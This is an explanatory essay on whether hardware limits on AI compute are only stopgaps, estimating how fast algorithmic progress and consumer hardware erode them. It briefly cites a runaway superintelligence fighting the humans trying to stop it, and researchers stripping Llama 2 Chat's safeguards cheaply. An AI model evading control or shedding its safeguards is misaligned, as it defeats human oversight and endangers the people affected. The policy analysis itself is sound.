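# Stopgap and Durable Measures Against AI Risk: How Limits on Computing Hardware Wear Off as Computing Gets Cheaper

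## Why limits on AI hardware are called stopgaps

Many proposals for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence work through hardware. Some restrict who may buy the specialised chips behind the most capable AI models, some attach legal duties to very large training runs, and some let governments switch chips off in an emergency. Critics often object that such limits only delay the risks, because computation that needs a data centre today will later run on ordinary computers, and no government can supervise all of them. For that reason, even some supporters of hardware limits call them stopgaps.

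### Compute, training and running

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours, or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Much of the survey explains why compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control.

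Training builds a model once. A program works through an enormous body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means giving it a question and getting an answer. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Most AI chips still spend their time on inference because people ask so many questions. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload.

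Much of the dispute over stopgaps arises because a computer far too weak to train an AI model may still be powerful enough to run a trained copy of it.

Training needs so many chips because of what researchers call scaling laws. Basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as developers add data, model size and compute, but each improvement takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. From 2010 to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Companies made up the difference by spending more on chips, which they wired together in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly during training.

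Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. At $40,000 a chip, the price the essayist Scott Alexander gave in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips alone would cost $800 million. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI scaling* that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

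Objects this large are hard to hide, and few companies can supply them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm or a leaked model. Chips can also be counted, even by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, and that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

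This is slightly too simple. Operators could put some data centres underground, and the leading AI developers together probably held less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published that month. A rule that bound only those companies would not cover the rest, which is a reason to aim rules at chips and data centres wherever they are.

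Four kinds of hardware rule come up again and again:

- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, or of the machines that make them, to particular countries, as the United States did with China in October 2022.
- Compute thresholds attach legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations; Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give the examples of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the American AI Diffusion Framework.
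- Chip registration obliges manufacturers, buyers and data-centre operators to tell a government where the chips are.
- Emergency cuts would let some authority switch off most of the world's AI chips for a limited period.

Sastry and colleagues expect rules on how people use AI as well as rules on hardware, but they doubt that rules on use can be enough against the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on little hardware, so regulators will struggle to find every copy, and thieves can steal models that their makers never published. A government can still see what is going on during training, which is a good reason for hardware rules. But the difficulty of tracking models after training is also half of the case against relying on those rules for long.

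### Buterin's five-year claim

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in his essay *d/acc* (January 2025) for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up protective technologies without handing more power to a central authority. He had first set out this programme about a year earlier, and the reply he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building defences would be a fine plan if the world had half a century to prepare, but that it might have three years until human-level AI and another three until superintelligence, in which case somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

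Buterin asked himself which regulation he would support if dangerous AI were five years away. He started with liability, which would make users, service providers or developers pay for the damage their AI causes. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He conceded that both measures have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps". A laptop, he wrote, will likely be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He concluded that "we need something more stable to buy time for", by which he meant defences against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation.

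Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported in November that Vitalik Buterin backs a slowdown in the race to build AI data centres. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* describes a newer essay in which he also asks for distributed defences, cross-border oversight and public access to models.

Buterin does not explain why cheaper computing would weaken a liability law, which makes people pay for damage and does not mention chips, but his discussion of who should pay suggests an answer. Users may be poor or anonymous, so he wants the companies that build and serve models to share liability. Once a model runs on a laptop, no service provider stands between the user and the harm. But he also floats liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, and cheaper computing would not weaken that. A power company with insecure computers remains easy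 to find and sue however cheap AI becomes, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to fix them. Buterin was probably too quick to group all liability with the hardware pause.

Buterin doesn't explain how he arrived at five years, and it is unclear from his sentence whether the laptop would train the model or only run it. Training takes far more computing. For a single H100 to do the training job of Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster five years later, in no more time, the number of chips required must fall by a factor of 20,000, or about 7.2 (20,000^(1/5)) every year. Some of that comes from better hardware. Alexander estimates that the price of a chip operation falls by 30% a year, which compounds to a roughly sixfold drop over five years. Better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3,400, or about fivefold every year.

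Running a model takes much less computing than training it. If one copy needs three dozen chips today, fitting it on one chip in five years requires a 36-fold improvement, or about 2-fold a year. If hardware supplies the same sixfold gain over that period, better methods need to contribute only about 1.4-fold a year. Both calculations treat a laptop as equal to an H100, though it is a good deal weaker, so they understate the improvement needed. Even so, they show that five years is a fairly modest forecast for running a former frontier model at home, but a very demanding one for training it there.

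For some dangers, running is all that matters. A criminal with a stolen or published model has no need to train anything.

### The argument in numbered premises

Buterin compresses a good deal into a few lines. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls over time.
2. The ability therefore reaches hardware that nobody can police.
3. Some abilities are dangerous once they are widely available.
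4. So limits on hardware delay the danger and do not remove it.
5. So people must spend the time that the limits buy on defences that last.

Each step can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

Checking premise 1 requires comparing models of equal ability from different years by the compute used to build them. This is hard because most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, become too easy within a few years or even months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical scale that can compare models even when no one has run the same tests on all of them. A steady fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on such a scale would support the premise, and a plateau would undercut it.

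Past trends cannot show how a hardware limit would change the pace of algorithmic progress. Sastry and colleagues observe that researchers need chips to try out new methods, so compute is arguably a cause of that progress. If so, a strict limit would slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, and a forecast based on years without limits would underestimate how long the limit would last. Restrictions could also speed up progress by giving researchers a reason to use less compute. But Sastry and colleagues think this incentive is already very strong without restrictions, so the slowing effect may well be larger.

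Premise 2 depends on how long an ability takes to reach consumer devices after it first appears at the frontier. The premise looks weak for now as a claim about training models, but much better as a claim about running them. Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US-Chinese agreement on AI. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, and nobody is going to assemble that many in secret. The largest training run so far to spread its chips over separate places reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. By early 2024, however, a phone could already run the image generator Stable Diffusion, if slowly.

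The phrase "nobody can police" also describes something that is partly a choice. Buterin leaves consumer hardware out of his pause because he does not want kill switches in laptops. Plan A would consider redesigning consumer chips so that they could not train AI, if production of phones and computers grew enough to make them a real loophole. Premise 2 depends on whether engineers could do that and whether the public would accept it, as much as on the speed of next year's laptops.

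Premise 3 is about harm, and cheapness alone is not evidence of it. The natural way to test the premise is to look at abilities that frightened people when they were new and see what happened once anyone could have them. A fairly clean test may come soon. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable over concerns that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Alexander wrote in July that, on current trends, open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would match Fable within six to twelve months. Safeguards on such models do not hold. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. If open equivalents of Fable spread and little harm follows, premise 3 loses support at that level of ability, though not at higher ones.

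The conclusion in step 4 follows only if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability. Sastry and colleagues distinguish two trends: a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, while the frontier gets more expensive for as long as extra compute keeps improving performance. The ability to help design a pathogen is a fixed level, and once it is cheap it stays cheap, so a hardware limit can only delay the danger. If the danger is instead that one developer builds a system far ahead of all others, only the owners of the largest clusters can cause the harm, and regulators could keep watching those owners for decades.

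Buterin's sentence about laptops concerns the pathogen sort of case, but his argument for the pause relies partly on the other sort. He writes that a tenfold to hundredfold cut in compute could decide whether a runaway superintelligence wins or loses a fast struggle against the humans trying to stop it. A limit that decided such a struggle would have done more than postpone it. Step 4 is therefore too general as stated, and the most important evidence is about whether greater scale keeps producing greater ability.

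Step 5 holds only if lasting defences exist and people can build them in the time available, which the earlier steps do not establish. Buterin is optimistic and thinks that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, but he gives no argument for this. The record of earlier delays would be evidence, as would trials of the defences against attackers who have capable AI.

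Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift their chips away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think this is most likely insufficient and want to use the year to work towards "a more durable policy regime", with Plan A as one candidate. Like Buterin, they see hardware limits as a way to buy time, but he wants to use that time to develop defences that work without control of the hardware, while they want to use it to improve that control.

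### Rules that expire and rules that wear off

Buterin's phrase "temporary stopgaps" runs together two things that are worth keeping apart.

Some rules are temporary by design. Buterin's proposed cut in compute, which he calls a soft pause, would end after a year or two, however powerful laptops had become by then. While it lasted, it could be almost fully effective.

Other rules have no end date but lose their effect over time, even if their wording stays the same. The American export controls of October 2022 covered data-centre AI chips and exempted consumer chips, such as those for gaming. Sastry and colleagues point out that consumer chips keep getting more powerful and could eventually be used for the purposes the controls aimed to prevent.

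Buterin's essay gives another example, the California bill SB-1047, which would have required safety tests from developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin had liked the high threshold because it spared smaller developers, but a year later he called the focus on training cost "fragile". The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had come close to the best models for a training cost of only $6 million, and the costs of newer models were shifting from training to running, which a limit on training cost does not count.

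A stopgap, in the strict sense, is a measure that protects people less as compute gets cheaper, even if the rule stays in force. A durable measure keeps protecting people after the dangerous ability has become widely available. The soft pause is primarily a temporary measure, but if governments kept renewing it, it would also become a stopgap, because each renewal would leave out more of the machines that matter.

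A rule that expires and a rule that wears off need different repairs. If a rule expires, regulators need to decide beforehand what should be ready when it ends. If it wears off, they need to revise it, and *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on the subject, advises them to update thresholds and add other measures. But regulators have reasons both to raise a threshold and to lower it, and they cannot do both. As spending on AI grows, more models cross a fixed threshold, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of them or raise it. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the ability that first worried the regulator with less compute than the threshold, so the regulator would have to lower it to keep covering models with that ability.

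Lowering the threshold also brings the rule closer to the small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues would exempt. They put this exemption first among their safeguards, to protect privacy and keep power from concentrating. If the ability keeps getting cheaper, the regulator will eventually have to choose between leaving it uncovered and regulating everybody's computer.

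## How the computing cost of a given AI ability falls

How soon a regulator faces that choice depends on how fast the computing cost of an ability falls. It falls because chip makers sell more operations for the same money every year, and because of algorithmic progress, in which researchers find methods and data that reach the same result in fewer operations.

The two gains multiply, because the cost of a training run is the number of operations times the price of each. If better methods cut the number of operations to a third, and better chips make each operation 1.3 times cheaper, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of 3.9. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the tendency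 of chips to double in density about every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. Together, the two gains amount to a 484-fold fall in cost, or about 2.4-fold a year, with methods contributing more than chips.

Estimates of the hardware gain are fairly close together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.3-fold a year. Alexander's figure of a 30% yearly fall in price is equivalent to a 1.4-fold gain. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a given AI performance fell 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of compute. If they were comparing logarithmic rates, as their other comparisons suggest, the price of compute fell about 1.5-fold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress matter more than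 these hardware estimates and vary far more widely.

### How much less training the same ability takes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes its figure for algorithmic progress, threefold a year, from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The newer estimate by Ho and colleagues is about sixfold a year.

Their statistical scale gives each model a single capability number, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

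C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share their data and methods but differ in size, so the differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. This value was then used to calculate b for other models, and among the most capable ones b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's rise adds as much capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

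By this estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly improvement at the frontier. A freeze on the size of training runs would not reduce this part of the improvement unless it also slowed research on methods.

The weak point of the estimate is k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. When k is small, a given improvement in methods is equivalent to a large increase in compute, so the estimate is large. Two of the Llama families give 4-fold and 5-fold a year, but the third gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Three families of four models each are little evidence for a number that so many forecasts use, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

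A more direct method, which doesn't use k, is to track the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of capability, and measure how fast that record falls. Ho and colleagues tried this as a check and found reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The same method gives a much higher figure with scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the record fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across capability levels, and 16-fold at the median level.

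The gap between 60 and 16 shows how much outliers can distort the estimate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one ability level, and it used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less. The drop came from Grok 3's inefficient use of compute, not from a tenfold improvement in methods that week.

Still, there are good reasons to expect catching up to be faster than progress at the frontier. A developer who comes second knows that the result is possible and can train on the first model's answers (distillation). They can also let their model reason for longer before it answers, which raises its score without adding to its training compute. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute,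 but it writes such long answers that it costs more to run.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to measure what the compute in the final training run achieves. That makes sense for forecasting the frontier, but someone reproducing a dangerous ability that already exists can use every shortcut, including distillation, so sixfold is probably too low for that case. Sixtyfold is probably too high, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training data. Roughly 10- to 20-fold seems a reasonable guess for catching up at the scale where companies work.

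### What an answer costs

People who only run models care about the price of an answer. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure refers to this price, and *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and finds that this price has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023.

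In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price fell roughly 80-fold a year, far faster than average, because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Projecting the first year's rate forward would therefore overestimate how quickly older abilities get cheaper.

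Epoch AI reported that the price per token, the fragment of text by which companies charge, fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) later found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, using archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. This matters for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and can be cheap per token but expensive per question.

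The choice of test could explain much of the remaining gap between 5- to 10-fold and 13-fold, since Roodman and Bye report 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on maths. The two studies also cover different periods.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of better methods from everything else that affects prices. They kept only open-weight models, because competition among hosts should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a price decline of about threefold a year remained. Price declines varied widely by ability, from 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores to only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

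The lowest estimate comes from Zhu (2026), who used 21,024 posted prices in *The Price of Intelligence* to build a price index like those of statistical agencies. Adjusted for model quality, the index fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks with suspected leaks changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, even though the ranking of the models hardly changed. The same problem could affect every estimate that relies on benchmark scores.

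Zhu's twofold and Epoch AI's 13-fold figures probably differ mainly because Zhu tracks prices across the market, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score. The cheapest way is more relevant to the stopgap argument because a criminal can choose it.

These price figures are unsuitable for calculations about training at home. They already reflect the falling cost of hardware, so multiplying them by 1.3 would count it twice. They also include companies' profit margins, which don't affect what a device can do. For running models at home, researchers can measure the lag directly from release dates.

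### From a yearly factor to a number of years

Suppose an ability needs R times as much computing as a device offers, and the need falls by a factor g each year relative to what the device offers. After t years the remaining shortfall is R/g^t. The device catches up when that equals 1, which gives the lag:

t = ln R / ln g

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP and a gaming card that performs 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. R is then about 33,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.4. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, the lag depends on algorithmic progress as follows:

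| Yearly algorithmic progress | Combined factor g | Lag for one card | Lag for 100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 40 years | 22 years |
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 7.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 6-fold | 7.8 | 5.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 78 | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |

Sixfold progress would make Buterin's figure of five years almost exactly right, even for training. Cheaper hardware contributes very little of that progress, so a hardware limit of this kind could last for decades if researchers stopped finding better methods.

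The figure for the gaming card is a reasonable assumption. It corresponds to running continuously for a year at about 95 trillion operations a second, close to half the rated speed of Nvidia's RTX 5090. An error here would matter little because the formula takes the logarithm of R. A card ten times slower would add only 1.1 years to the lag at sixfold progress. The hardware rate also matters little when methods are improving quickly. A rate of 1.5-fold a year would shorten the five-year lag by about four months.

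The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, and it is the number researchers know least well. In October 2026, GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examined whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips, and uncertainty about efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the rate could also rise, because finding better algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early.

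The formula also leaves out memory. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, about 20 times the memory of an RTX 5090, and training needs several times more than that. A card fast enough to finish training in a year may therefore still lack the memory to hold the model. Better methods help with this only if they also make the model smaller. Using 100 cards would help with memory, but home internet connections between them would be slow.

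The formula also leaves out the experiments that come before a successful run. This probably matters less for someone who copies published methods than for someone who has to invent them. On balance, the omissions make the lags in the table too short for a lone hobbyist, perhaps by several years.

### Methods that work only at large scale

More seriously, the table assumes that a better method helps everyone equally. Many methods save a great deal of compute in a large training run but little or none in a small one. If most progress comes from such methods, the rate at the frontier is a poor guide to what someone with a gaming card can do. The sixfold estimate doesn't settle this, because Ho and colleagues assumed that compute needs fall equally fast at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP and lacked the data to test that assumption.

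Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared compute-dependent and compute-independent methods using nanoGPT, a compact program for training small language models. They measured each method's "compute-equivalent gain", the compute a baseline model needs to reach a given result divided by the compute needed with the new method. Three methods that they had classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal numbers, rotary position embeddings encode word order, and FlashAttention reorganises a calculation so that the chip moves less data. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline at the larger size.

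In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, compares that 3.5-fold gain with the 10- to 50-fold gains recorded for compute-dependent methods at large scale. The main example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. He estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better algorithms.

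The experiments are weak support for so high a share. The models had about 165 million parameters, and two sizes are few for finding a trend. The team did not test mixture of experts, a design that activates only a small part of the network for each word. They classed it as compute-dependent based on the literature, because it helps most in runs above 10^23 FLOP. They also noted that it still needs enough memory for the whole network and fast links between chips, which home users lack.

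*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence because it measures how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, changes with scale. In both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of training compute C, as C^(-a) for the LSTM and C^(-b) for the transformer, where b is larger than a. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(b/a - 1), which grows without limit as training runs get larger.

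In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute used: the transformer, and a correction to how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. At 10^16 FLOP, the efficiency gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

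The last comparison is less favorable to hardware limits than it sounds, because the gaming card in the example could do 10^16 FLOP in under two minutes. In a year the card could do 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a quarter of the 2023 figure. If the gain rises as a power of compute between the two points, a run of that size would have gained about 2,000-fold, or twofold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for the larger run. Scale dependence therefore holds back someone who trains for an afternoon far more than someone willing to train for a year.

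The findings of Gundlach and colleagues lower the general estimate of progress. With methods improving twofold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the lag for one card is 11 years, about double the lag at sixfold. That may be too long, because Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reasoning models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most improvements in data. They also extrapolate a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. But 11 years could be too short if newer methods such as mixture of experts need more compute than the card can supply in a year.

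Gundlach and colleagues raise a further difficulty for every forecast in this area, which is that the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts would improve in efficiency by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The same series would show no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer, since its advantage would stay at a constant factor of two. Fast measured progress can therefore come partly from growing budgets rather than new inventions, and a small developer with a fixed budget would see none of that part.

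In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (November 2026) argues that this distortion is probably small in the figures that AI companies use. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget and estimate how much computing the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because the company's budget only tripled.

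This seems right for Davidson's question, which is whether AI companies could improve their models very quickly with a fixed stock of chips. It is a much less reliable guide to what small developers could do. The gaming card supplies 33,000 times less computing than the run it has to match, and a correction that is small when computing triples can be large across a gap of that size. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts reduces the computing needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 at 10^25.

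Scale dependence also supports Sastry and colleagues' point that a limit on chips would slow research. Researchers without large clusters may abandon a method that looks useless in a small experiment and never learn that it works at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Sanderson and colleagues agree that limits would slow it but expect compute-independent methods to keep appearing. Methods that have already been published would remain available under such limits.

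A limit on hardware will wear off for medium-sized companies and governments with a few thousand chips long before it wears off for people at home. DeepSeek V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B after 2.8 million chip-hours of training, against 30.8 million for Llama, using H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Josephson notes that DeepSeek V3's most important methods were compute-dependent. DeepSeek had enough chips to benefit from them, while a single H800 would have needed 318 years to do the same training.

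## How long frontier abilities take to reach consumer devices

Buterin's forecast that a laptop will do a supercomputer's work five years later could mean three things. The laptop might run a small, newer model that matches an old frontier model, run the old frontier model itself, or train a model of that quality from scratch. Each has its own diffusion lag, which is the time an ability takes to get from the frontier to a given kind of cheaper hardware. The lag is roughly a year for the small, newer model. For the other two, it is usually several years and could be much longer.

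Faster chips explain little of this. IBM's Blue Gene/L became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2004, when it ran a standard test at 70.7 trillion operations a second. Desktop computers reached that speed 18 years later, in October 2022, with an Nvidia gaming card that peaked at about 83 trillion. Its successor, the RTX 5090 from January 2025, peaks at 104.8 trillion, according to ChipVersus' *GeForce RTX 5090*. The comparison favors the cards, because the supercomputer's test used 64-bit numbers and the cards' figures are for 32-bit numbers. At 64 bits, the RTX 5090 reaches only about 1.6 trillion operations a second, not much more than the fastest machine of 1997. AI models work well with less precise numbers, so 18 years is the fairer figure, but it is still more than three times Buterin's five.

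### How a small model catches up with a large one

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a reasoning model that people could use only through the company's servers. By the end of May 2025, anyone could download DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model with 8.2 billion parameters. In scores that Epoch AI collected, the small model got 61% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 60% for o1-mini. The two tied at 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and the small model was one point behind on the Intelligence Index. This level of performance took eight and a half months to reach a model that fits on a laptop.

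The Chinese company Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3-8B, so DeepSeek could start from a trained model and alter it without asking permission. Nobody can undo such a release. As the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people can copy the weights, pass them on, and run them where no one is watching.

DeepSeek then used distillation. Its large R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, wrote out solutions to many problems, and DeepSeek trained the small model to imitate them. This takes much less computing than having the small model learn by trial and error, because a small model rarely finds a good solution to a hard problem and learns little from its failures, but it can learn from every worked solution. The large model has already done the computing needed to find the solutions, and any number of small models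 can learn from them.

Compression makes the model small enough for an ordinary laptop. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, so 8.2 billion parameters fill about 16 gigabytes. Four-bit compression rounds each number to one of 16 values, and small groups of parameters share a scaling factor that fits those values to the group's range. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, including the scaling factors, which reduces the model to 4.4 gigabytes.

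Moderate rounding loses some information but does little damage to a model's performance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes a check in which an 8-bit version of a large Chinese model reproduced the scores its developer had reported on two tests. The damage usually grows at four bits and below, and it may be worse on long tasks, where small errors can add up.

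### Epoch AI's comparison of gaming cards with the frontier

A single pair of models could match by luck. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI looked for the general pattern. They first worked out the largest model that fits in the memory of one gaming card at four bits per parameter. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and they set aside about 9 of those for the text the model is working on and other software. That left room for about 40 billion parameters. The limit for the older RTX 4090 was about 28 billion.

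They then collected the scores of the best open-weight models under these limits, fitted a straight line to the scores over time, and did the same for the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance in time between the two lines. It was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The four results are not independent, because the Intelligence Index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

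Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since developers can't train a model on the answers to questions that people make up on the spot. They can still train it to write in a style that voters like, so even 12.4 months could be too short. However, the small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap in scores was narrowing.

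The memory calculation also favors the small models. It assumes the model works on about 8,000 tokens at a time, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Storing that much text would take about 15 gibibytes instead of 6.6. The largest model that fits on the card would then have about 25 billion parameters, which rules out several of the best models in the comparison. Engineers can store the text more compactly, so the true limit is probably somewhere in between.

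Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, has no newer edition of this comparison. The closest thing to an update is *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), which tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. That laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47 over those two years. The score of 47 could be too high, because the laptop needed a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with many of its parameters cut to about two bits, which may have lowered its quality. Still, a rise of this size with no extra memory must have come mostly from better models and better compression.

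Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from its comparison that any ability that appears at the frontier will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That is reasonable for the abilities the benchmarks measure. Whether it holds for abilities that are harder to test depends partly on how far large open-weight models trail the frontier, since developers often use those models to train small ones.

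### How far the best open-weight models trail

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to measure how far open-weight models of any size lagged behind the frontier from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of that model. The lag averaged four months, compared with the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

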